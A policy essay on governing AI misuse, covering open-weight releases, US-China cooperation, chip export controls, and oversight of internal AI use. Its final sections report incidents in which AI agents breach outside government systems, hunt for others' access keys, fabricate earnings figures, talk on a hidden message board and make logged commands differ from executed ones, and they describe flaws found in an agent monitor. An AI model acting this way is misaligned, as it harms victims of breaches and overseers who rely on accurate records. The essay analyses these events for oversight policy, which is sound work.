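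One developer's precautions help less if other developers don't take them, because an attacker refused by one model can ask another. In Tech Against Terrorism's 2026 test of 27 models, about a third of the answers gave an attacker useful help. If each model had a one-in-three chance of giving a useful answer, independently of the others, an attacker who asked five would get at least one useful answer 87% of the time. The risk therefore probably depends more on the least careful developers than on the average one.

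### The dispute over open releases

The day after the August briefing, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were considering extending the review to open-weight models. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, supports the idea. He sees great value in open weights, which let businesses adapt a model to specialised uses and keep a few large companies from dominating the market. He calls a general ban terrible, but argues that a developer's duty to reduce risk shouldn't depend on a business decision about how to distribute its model.

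His best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. During a security test, this closed model reached the internet through an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. The current framework would not subject that version to government review, even though Meta could never recall it once the weights were public.

Opponents reply that reviewing an open-weight model's safeguards is pointless if users can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can also defeat a closed model's safeguards, by distilling the model or training it further. This answer is weak because a closed model's provider can watch for both and close the account. A better answer is that a review can ignore the safeguards and measure what a modified version could do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Such a measurement matters more when the safeguards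 are easier to remove.

MacCarthy also mentions a test in which Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked an open-weight model without its guardrails for help in starting a pandemic. The model answered, but a proper review would have to establish whether the answer would have worked.

Enforcement is the more serious problem. The journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, argues that weights spread around the world in minutes, so an American ban would stop only honest companies and researchers. MacCarthy compares this with the claim that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have them. He notes that laws against guns save lives even though some criminals still get guns. Most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach.

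The comparison with guns works for careless and half-committed attackers, who may give up if a model disappears from the usual sites. It doesn't work for determined attackers, because anyone who shares a model keeps a copy, unlike a criminal who sells a gun, and a single download can supply any number of people. The size of the largest models makes enforcement easier for now, but it will help less as smaller models catch up in capability.

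Developers abroad are even harder to reach. Extending the review would do little about Chinese models unless companies such as Moonshot chose to join, and they are unlikely to voluntarily give the National Security Agency a new model for 30 days. MacCarthy proposes that Congress make the reviews mandatory and that compliance be a condition of access to the American market. A Chinese company with many American customers might then accept some form of testing. Another might publish the weights and give up those customers, and American businesses would lose a cheap model that criminals could still use.

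A rule that bound only American developers could also send users to foreign models with weaker safeguards. A narrow rule would limit this effect. It could require worst-case testing only for the few models near the frontier, and delay publication only when a modified version gave substantial help with a mass-casualty attack. Most open-weight models could still be released with little difficulty. Such a rule might still come in time for biology, where no one has shown that AI enables novices to succeed in the laboratory. In hacking, very capable weights are already public, so a rule could at most slow the next advance.

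### Cooperation between the United States and China

Since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, any limit on open releases depends heavily on the Chinese government. MacCarthy thinks the US and Chinese governments can cooperate on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, as long as the common interest is clear, narrow and technical. They already work together against child abuse networks and online scam centres.

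The two governments share an interest in keeping biological and cyber weapons from their own citizens. A virus released by a terrorist in one country would soon reach the other, and a ransomware gang can use a Chinese model against a Chinese hospital.

The United States and China have begun talks on AI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on the subject and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China's account stressed keeping AI under human control. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must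 always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Such an agreement would restrain governments but not terrorists.

The incident channel could be more useful. If American investigators found an attacker using a Chinese model in a new way, they could warn its developer and other likely victims within hours. But officials on either side may withhold a warning if they expect it to help a rival, and American agencies made their distillation accusations against Chinese companies in the same month as the summit.

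An agreement between the two governments has better prospects in biology than in hacking. Both use software flaws for spying, so each has a reason to conceal what it knows and to suspect the other's proposals, but neither gains anything from a stranger being able to make a biological virus. They could agree that developers in both countries must test modified versions of their most capable models for biological danger before publishing the weights, and must delay publication if the results are bad. Each government could run the tests in its own country and share only the outcome, which would protect commercial secrets but require some trust that the other had run the tests honestly.

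China would have to give up an advantage, because open weights have won its companies users around the world. MacCarthy argues that American demands for testing would be more persuasive if American open-weight models were tested too, and that their current exemption gives away an incentive for China to cooperate. Even a firm agreement would cover only future releases.

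## Controls on chips and cloud computing

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, but anyone who wants to run it still needs a computer with enough memory. Governments can therefore try to control the hardware even where they cannot observe its use. Chips are physical, so officials can count them and stop them at a border, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Kembery quotes a 2024 paper in which Sastry and colleagues call computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". The largest models also need many chips at once, and buying or renting that many is easier to notice than buying one.

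### How much hardware a model needs

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the fast memory attached to the chips. The memory they occupy is:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes when stored at 4 bits each, a common way to save space. Nvidia's H200, an accelerator (a chip made for AI work in data centres), has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters would fill ten of them and leave almost no room for the text the model is working on. Servers usually hold eight such chips, so in practice running Kimi K3 takes two servers, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored the same way, takes up only 15 gigabytes and fits on a single graphics card sold for computer games.

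Controls on data-centre chips can keep the newest large open-weight models away from many people, but only until small models can do the same things. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier models within about a year. The best large open-weight models take four to seven months to catch up with the frontier in hacking. If both figures hold, even a perfect control on large machines would delay attackers by only another five to eight months. Epoch used general benchmarks, so the delay could be longer or shorter for hacking or biology.

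Shrinking a model is not easy. Kembery describes how Microsoft's Phi models matched rivals about twice their size, partly because Microsoft trained them on textbook-style exercises written by another model. Matching Kimi K3 with 30 billion parameters would take more than six such halvings. But an attacker doesn't need a small model that matches Kimi K3 at everything.

Software can also keep part of a large model in a computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper but makes the model much slower. The slowdown is a serious handicap for a hacking agent that takes thousands of steps, but it matters much less to someone who wants a few answers about a virus and can wait overnight.

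### Treating chips like uranium

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose that governments treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium, to keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors" (terrorist groups and small pariah states). Sellers of high-end chips would need a licence naming the buyer, and owners would report every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres, aided by tamper-evident cameras, and make sure that supposedly obsolete chips were not resold. The chips could also report their location, connect only to approved chips, and stop working unless a trusted authority regularly renewed their permission.

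The wider strategy also covers national competitiveness and deterrence between states. Its plan for nonproliferation has three parts, and this "compute security" is the first. The second is protecting model weights from terrorists and disloyal employees. Hendrycks and colleagues do not think companies can realistically protect weights from a superpower, because doing so could take years and drive away the foreign researchers they depend on. They think publicly releasing a model that could help people make weapons of mass destruction could be far worse than a rival state stealing it, and they want countries to agree not to publish the weights of any model with an expert virologist's skill. The third part is safeguards, including refusals, filters, checks on customers, and partial liability for developers whose models help someone cause mass harm.

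The comparison with uranium depends on the assumption that computing power largely determines what AI can do. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used for a model and its benchmark scores. This is a good reason to think that chip controls can limit who trains a frontier model, but a weaker reason to think they can limit who uses one. Unlike a kilogram of uranium, which two groups cannot both use to build bombs, a model trained once can be downloaded and run by millions of people.

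Chip controls therefore work against terrorists only while the weights of dangerous models remain secret or too large for them to run. Weights of models that are very capable at hacking are already public, and the strategy's proposed limit on virology models would need Chinese support. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival states to cooperate out of self-preservation, as the United States did when it helped Russia secure its nuclear and chemical weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed. But the United States also uses chip controls to hold back Chinese AI companies, which gives China a reason to resist a system for tracking chips.

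Supporters of the strategy hope that several imperfect layers will stop most attempts, and that each new generation of chips will be harder to misuse. Toner's objection to lasting containment still applies, because the hardware layer weakens every year as capabilities get cheaper. This is part of her case for putting more effort into resilience.

### American export controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in stages since October 2022. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the aim as limiting Chinese companies' ability to build and run frontier models. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply these chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even for delivery elsewhere. Officials confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement still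 applied, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026).

In January 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed its policy on sales of some chips to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider each application individually instead of presuming that they will refuse it. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) limit shipments of each chip to China and Macau to half the volume of that chip sold for use in the United States. Buyers must also check their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use.

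Chinese companies could often rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the Commerce Department had ruled in 2009 and again in 2014 that its export controls did not cover renting out computing power. A new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), narrowed that exception on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies from China or other countries under American arms embargoes. Data centres that already provide such computing power have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia,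 Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk that chips will be diverted.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H200s. The two servers that could run Kimi K3 contain 16, about 2% of the threshold. The threshold makes sense for a rule aimed at large Chinese AI projects, but it doesn't cover a gang that rents two servers. Export controls also don't cover an American who buys the same servers legally in the United States.

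Congress may soon tighten the controls. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill on 8 December, and that it includes three measures on chips. Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) reports that the bill takes language from the AI Overwatch Act, the Match Act and the Chip Security Act. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, explains that the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. These chips are a generation ahead of the H200. The measures have a good chance of becoming law, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

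### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to detect whether anyone had diverted them. The options include inspections, statements by the companies that own the chips, and location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

A location signal shows the farthest a chip could be from a trusted server. The server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 2,000 kilometres. The chip must then be within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore, which rules out Beijing and Shenzhen. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed up the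 signal, and so cannot make a distant chip seem close without copying its key. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that using several servers could locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. Nvidia already sells a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres.

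In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out that the version a House committee passed in March would let officials choose periodic audits instead of location signals. Owners who know when inspectors are coming can hide the evidence, so surprise visits would be an obvious improvement. The committee's version also gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement.

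Even a perfect location check shows only where a chip is. A chip in an approved data centre in Singapore would pass the check even if a criminal on another continent were using it over the internet.

### What cloud companies and hosts could do

Someone who needs two servers for a week will usually rent them, which gives the cloud company a chance to check the customer. The November rule requires data centres to investigate who owns their customers, but its purpose is to find Chinese companies, not terrorists. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

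A law aimed at terrorists and criminals would need a much lower threshold. For example, it could require proof of identity from anyone who rents more than a terabyte of accelerator memory, which would cover customers running Kimi K3 but few hobbyists. As smaller models improved, the government would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would subject more innocent customers to the requirement.

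Cloud companies can also learn something from how customers use their machines, without reading any prompts or files:

| What the company can see | What it may suggest | What it does not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Payment and account details | A link to a banned customer | Whether the customer is acting for someone else |
| Number of chips and length of rental | Thousands of chips for weeks suggest training; a few suggest inference | Which model the customer is running |
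| Traffic between the chips | Heavy, steady traffic suggests training | What the customer is training the model to do |
| Connections to the internet | Probing thousands of unfamiliar systems suggests hacking | Whether the systems' owners agreed to a security test |

Signs of misuse that are visible from outside are more useful against cyberattacks than against biological attacks. An AI agent attacking hospitals has to contact their computers, and a victim who traces the attack to a rented machine can ask the cloud company to shut it down. But a conversation about making a virus produces a few pages of text and looks like any other conversation from outside.

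Firms that host open-weight models for customers can do much more, because they receive the prompts in readable form. A government could require them to filter requests for help with mass-casualty attacks and report the most serious ones, as it might require of closed-model providers. None of the American measures described above requires this. Such a rule would restore, for hosted use, some of the protection lost when a developer publishes the weights. A determined attacker could instead rent bare machines and run the model on them, so the rule would work better with identity checks on those rentals. Both would still be hard to enforce against foreign hosts and small resellers.

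### Smuggled, older and foreign chips

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this hearing was the first time Huang had acknowledged that people were smuggling Nvidia's advanced AI chips into China. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

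The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The November rule covers all three countries, but it is too recent to judge.

Smuggling weakens controls on small users more than controls on large ones. Suppose enforcement stops 90% of smuggled chips. A company that tried to smuggle in 10,000 would get only 1,000 and have to train a smaller model. But those 1,000 chips would let about 60 groups run Kimi K3 on 16 chips each.

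Chips already sold are another gap. The committee's version of the Chip Security Act applies to chips exported or transferred after the requirement begins, so it would not cover a server that stays where it is. Hendrycks and colleagues note that manufacturers could add location checks to some existing chips through a software update, but an owner with something to hide has a strong reason not to install it. Old chips can run each new generation of smaller models until they wear out or become uneconomic.

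Foreign supply also limits the controls. China makes its own AI accelerators, including Huawei's Ascend chips, and the United States cannot make their buyers register or report their location. The November rule may keep Chinese chips behind by making it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made abroad. But a chip too slow to train a competitive frontier model may still be fast enough to run a published one.

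### Control over lawful computing

Nearly everyone who buys or rents AI chips has a lawful purpose, and tracking them all would give governments considerable power over ordinary computing. The most worrying proposal is for chips that stop working unless an authority renews their permission. A government could withhold renewal from a foreign country in a trade dispute, or from a newspaper at home. A hacker who disrupted the renewal system might shut down thousands of hospital computers, causing the kind of disaster the controls are meant to prevent. Customers who feared either outcome would have good reason to buy Chinese chips instead.

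The objection is weaker against keeping records of large purchases. Few organisations buy hundreds of accelerators, most of them are companies that already keep such records, and a register does not let anyone switch a machine off. The objection is much stronger against controls on consumer hardware. To control who can run a 30-billion-parameter model, a government would have to license gaming computers. That would burden millions of innocent owners, and an attacker could still use a graphics card bought before the law took effect.

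## Oversight of AI use inside companies and governments

Chip controls do little to prevent misuse by organisations that own their chips lawfully. An AI company runs unreleased models in data centres it controls, and a defence ministry can run a model on a classified network. If someone in either organisation misuses a model, usually only their colleagues can notice in time.

### Why the strongest systems appear first in private

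A developer can use a model as soon as training ends, often well before anyone else can. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and had finished Voice Engine, a speech model, more than a year before the public saw it.

Companies spend some of that time on safety tests, but they also have a commercial reason to wait. A developer may gain more from using a model for AI research than from selling it, and selling it would give competitors the same help. Stix and colleagues therefore expect companies to keep more of their best systems private, possibly for as long as those systems are in use, but acknowledge that the public evidence for this is limited. The models that found this year's weaknesses in cryptography were also unreleased.

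Insiders may also face fewer safeguards than customers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes the "helpful-only" models that companies use for research, which comply with any request. Employees with the right permissions can rewrite a model's standing instructions, and an internal model may be able to edit the company's code or start a training run.

Access to internal models can also spread beyond the company. According to AI Frontiers, a member of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in July 2025.

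### Misuse by an employee, an executive or an official

The July break-in at Hugging Face was not insider misuse, which requires a person who intends harm. To tell a deliberate attack from a failure of control, investigators need to see the instructions the models received.

An employee might use an unreleased hacking model to steal from a bank, or copy the model and sell it. Stix and colleagues mention a subtler possibility, in which an employee tampers with the training of the next model so that it and its successors stay secretly loyal to them.

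Executives have less need to hide their use of AI, because they can authorise it themselves. A company may restrict its strongest model to a few leaders to prevent theft, but this also excludes most of the people who might object to how it is used. Stix and colleagues worry that a company could use such a model to gain economic and political power before any government noticed. There is no public evidence that this has happened, though secret use of this kind would leave little.

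An official could use AI for repression. East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people in 1989, many of whom spent their days listening, reading and filing. With a model, a far smaller staff could go through intercepted messages and list the government's critics.

Seizing power has also required many people to cooperate. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI agents did the surveillance, hacking and planning, plotters would need fewer people to cooperate, though they would still need soldiers for as long as soldiers carry the weapons.

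### What the law requires for internal use

Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union. In most of them, "deploy" could mean more than releasing a product, and some explicitly covered internal use. But a word that a court could read broadly gives a company little guidance. Some later laws are more specific.

Kwon and Casper studied the main frontier AI rules of 2025 and found three gaps. The first is that the rules' scope is unclear. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word.

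Another gap is that internal models change constantly between the reports the law requires. A company could assess a model in January and retrain it every day in February. If the company considered each change minor, it would not have to disclose anything new until the next regular report, even if the changes added up to a much more capable model.

Regulators depend on AI companies for information. A proposed federal law would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but officials would first have to know that there was a model worth asking about. An unreleased model doesn't attract the users, researchers and journalists who might notice a problem in a released product.

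The position in December 2026 is as follows:

| | EU AI Act and its code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Internal use | Companies that signed the code must manage severe risks throughout a model's life | Publish how they handle the risks; send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months | As in California, plus registration every two years |
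| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone may soon die or be badly hurt | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergencies |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU's penalties are by far the heaviest. A fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Kwon and Casper think the EU rules cover most internal systems, but exactly what they cover is untested. Developers must give the EU a detailed report on a model only when they put it on the market. For a purely internal model, officials mainly get a general description of the company's safety procedures.

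None of these laws is well suited to catching a dishonest insider. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers catastrophes, some cases in which a model deceives its developer, and deaths or injuries caused by stolen weights or a loss of control. An employee who secretly used an unreleased model to rob a bank would probably not trigger a report. The quarterly documents are summaries without the underlying data, and neither state law gives officials a way to verify them. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

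The EU AI Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The state laws regulate developers, not the federal agencies that use their models.

### How late outsiders learned of OpenAI's incidents

OpenAI's incidents in 2026 show how long outsiders may wait to learn what happens inside an AI company. These were failures of control, and there is no sign that anyone at the company intended them. An insider who did intend harm would also try to hide it, so the delays could be longer.

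On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into four Australian government systems, including a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) explains that the agent had found a way to make the server run its instructions without a password. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the agent opened both public and non-public files.

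OpenAI did not notice until mid-August, when the Hugging Face break-in led it to review old activity. It told the Australian government almost four weeks later, in an email to a public inbox on 10 September. The government was slow too. Staff read the email the next day, but the country's cyber defence agency heard of it only on 15 September, and officials first asked OpenAI for details a week after that. OpenAI has said it wanted to finish its investigation first, but should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

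The email came 84 days after the breach. A 72-hour reporting deadline would have removed most of the last four weeks of that delay. It would not have shortened the first two months, because the company had not yet noticed the breach, so faster reporting also depends on better monitoring.

OpenAI's monitoring had large gaps. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's AI agents had been leaving each other notes for months on a message board that employees didn't know about. The company had closely monitored only what it called the "highest risk workloads".

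On 16 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents. In one, a model searched public code for other people's access keys, and when it still could not get the information it needed, it made up earnings figures. The earliest of the six happened in October 2025, about eleven months before the public learned of it. By 16 October, the company had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

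OpenAI now aims to publish simple safety incidents within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Complex cases involving third parties will take longer. These include breaches like the one in Australia, where the victims are the outsiders who most need a warning. Disclosure is also voluntary, and OpenAI decides what counts as an incident. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing its incidents, since a competitor that published nothing would look safer.

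### OpenAI's new controls

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out stricter controls, which 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes in detail. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without an internet connection and monitors all internal use in which a model can operate tools. Employees using a model for everyday work face the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons as customers. A central control room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

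An incident at OpenAI on 20 September shows why giving the order to shut down an AI system matters as much as having the means to do it. A model in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. Software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the work for about two and a half hours. It then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October.

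OpenAI has been using its own strongest models to attack the new barriers and look for weaknesses. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet.

Like other internal monitoring, the controls protect more against ordinary employees than against the company's leaders. An internal safety group reviews important decisions and a board committee supervises that group, but no one outside the company monitors how the controls operate.

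### Who oversees classified use

Governments have more formal oversight than companies do, but secrecy weakens it. A legislature can summon officials and cut off funding. The US congressional intelligence committees can see classified material, but they depend heavily on the agencies to provide it. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that CIA officers had improperly searched computers used by Senate staff investigating the agency.

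Courts can order a programme to stop, but usually someone has to bring a case first. In Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013), the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to secret surveillance because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to intercept their messages. Months later, Edward Snowden leaked proof that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. An appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law did not permit this collection, which a secret court had been approving since 2006.

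Inspectors general work inside American agencies and can demand documents that outsiders will never see, but the president can dismiss them. President Trump removed about 17 in January 2025. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

None of these overseers was designed to examine a system that makes thousands of recommendations a day. To do that, they need people who understand AI and records detailed enough to reconstruct a decision. According to Whitford (2026), in *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US*, the US government's civilian and intelligence agencies do not seem to coordinate even their assessments of commercial models well.

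### Maven and the Minab school strike

Military use of AI is growing quickly. Expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) flagged the AI industry's turn towards military work as an emerging source of harm. The best-known system, the data company Palantir's Maven, combines intelligence from many sources and helps the American military choose targets.

In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran.

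The cause is disputed. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the war began.

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, but Anthropic apparently knew little more than the public about whether Claude was used in the strike. In June, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision in such strikes and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

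Nothing published suggests that anyone meant to hit a school, so the strike appears to have been an error rather than misuse. But if a commander had deliberately attacked civilians, outsiders would have faced the same secrecy, and the commander could have blamed old data or faulty software. To tell error from misuse, an investigator would need to know what Maven recommended, which images it used, who approved the strike and how long they spent reviewing it.

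### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to limit how a government uses its AI through their contract. Anthropic did not allow the Pentagon to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026, the Pentagon demanded permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused.

The Pentagon argued that an elected government should decide how to defend the country, and that the law already forbids the abuses Anthropic feared. This is a good argument, since nobody elected Anthropic and a general can't let a supplier veto an operation halfway through. Amodei replied that the law had not yet adapted to AI. The government can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing, for example, and AI could assemble them into a picture of almost anyone's life. He also argued that current models were not reliable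 enough to choose targets on their own.

On 27 February, the day before the war began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that a foreign enemy might exploit. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, and the early rulings conflicted.

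A contract is therefore a weak restraint on a determined government, which can change supplier, punish one that refuses, or turn to an open-weight model, which has no supplier to object. Contract terms are also hard to enforce when the use is secret, as Amodei's uncertainty about Minab shows. Still, Congress and voters learned from Anthropic's refusal which uses the Pentagon wanted to keep open, and they could not easily have learned that from a classified programme.

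### Protecting whistleblowers

An insider who sees misuse may be the only person who can report it. Whistleblowing works best against schemes that need many people. If each person who knew of a scheme had a 10% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be 99.5% with 50 people but only 41% with five. An executive can therefore make a report less likely by involving fewer people, and AI agents make that easier by doing work that once required colleagues.

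SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to manage the most serious safety risks. The law also requires large developers to let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company and to send them monthly updates on the investigation. But an engineer outside the safety team, or one who has seen an ordinary crime, may have to rely on California's more general protections. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in the RAISE Act.

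People who report misuse can still suffer for it, even when the law protects them. Until May 2024, OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised the company. In government, a person who reveals classified information to a journalist may go to prison. The lawful alternative is to report to an inspector general or a congressional committee, which works only if those bodies are independent of the person accused.

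### Keeping logs that insiders cannot rewrite

A good log records who gave a model its instructions, what the model did and who approved it. To make tampering visible, software can compute a short code from each entry and the previous entry's code, so that changing an old entry changes every code after it. If an outsider such as a court or regulator receives the latest code every day, the company or agency cannot secretly rewrite earlier entries, and the outsider does not need to see them.

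Such a log would help investigators reconstruct an employee's theft or a strike like the one on Minab, but it would not stop either unless somebody was also watching. It protects only the records that reach it, so the easiest way to defeat it is to keep something from being recorded.

METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risks, ran into this problem at OpenAI when they examined the agents' records after the Hugging Face break-in. Charnock and colleagues report that about 10% of the activity was missing from the transcripts, and that in roughly 7% of the transcripts reviewed, agents had used tricks to make the recorded commands differ from the ones they ran. Even a small gap in monitoring can matter a great deal if it includes the most dangerous work. OpenAI had said that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic, but the software that reads models' reasoning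 had not been running on the hacking tests where the trouble began.

People who control the logging system can defeat it more thoroughly. An administrator could exempt a project from the log, and an executive could order the exemption. To detect this, outsiders would need to compare the log with something harder to hide, such as the total computing power the company used. If the chips ran for 100 hours and the log accounts for only 80, the company would need to explain the other 20 hours.

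### Placing outside assessors inside companies

In a paper for GovAI, Charnock and colleagues recommend giving independent experts much the same access as employees have. The experts would work in a company's offices, question its staff and test its systems. Banks, nuclear plants and meat producers already accept inspectors on site.

In March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. Changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, which made that activity much less likely to be monitored. The system also missed work that agents had passed on to other agents. A dishonest employee might have found either flaw, though an outsider testing a copy of the model probably would not have.

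The second assessment was harder. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six. They had to examine about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, so they relied on AI agents. The agents cost roughly $400,000 to run and often made mistakes. METR and Redwood could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data.

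Since then, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have committed to hosting such assessors, and Anthropic's arrangement is meant to be continuous. Charnock and colleagues want the assessors to publish detailed reports at least every quarter and keep editorial control, so that a company can remove secrets but not embarrassing findings. The assessors would take unresolved concerns to the company's board and, if that fails in a serious case, to the government.

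Under the proposal, assessors would start by examining how agents are monitored, what limits they have, and whether models behave as intended. Assessors may come across an employee's misuse this way, but they would not be looking for a corrupt executive. An executive could run a secret project on machines the assessors never visit. If the company hosts the assessors voluntarily, the executive could also end the arrangement when they come close to discovering the project.

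A legal right of access would be harder to withdraw. In *Send them in*, the policy writer Leicht argues that the government needs permanent outside observers at AI companies because many dangerous decisions come long before a release. A commentary in Fortune supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill under which independent experts would judge whether companies' safety frameworks work. However, officials could use assessors to pressure a company or learn its secrets, which is a real concern when the government is also a customer. Assessors who report to a court or an independent regulator as well as to ministers would be harder to misuse.

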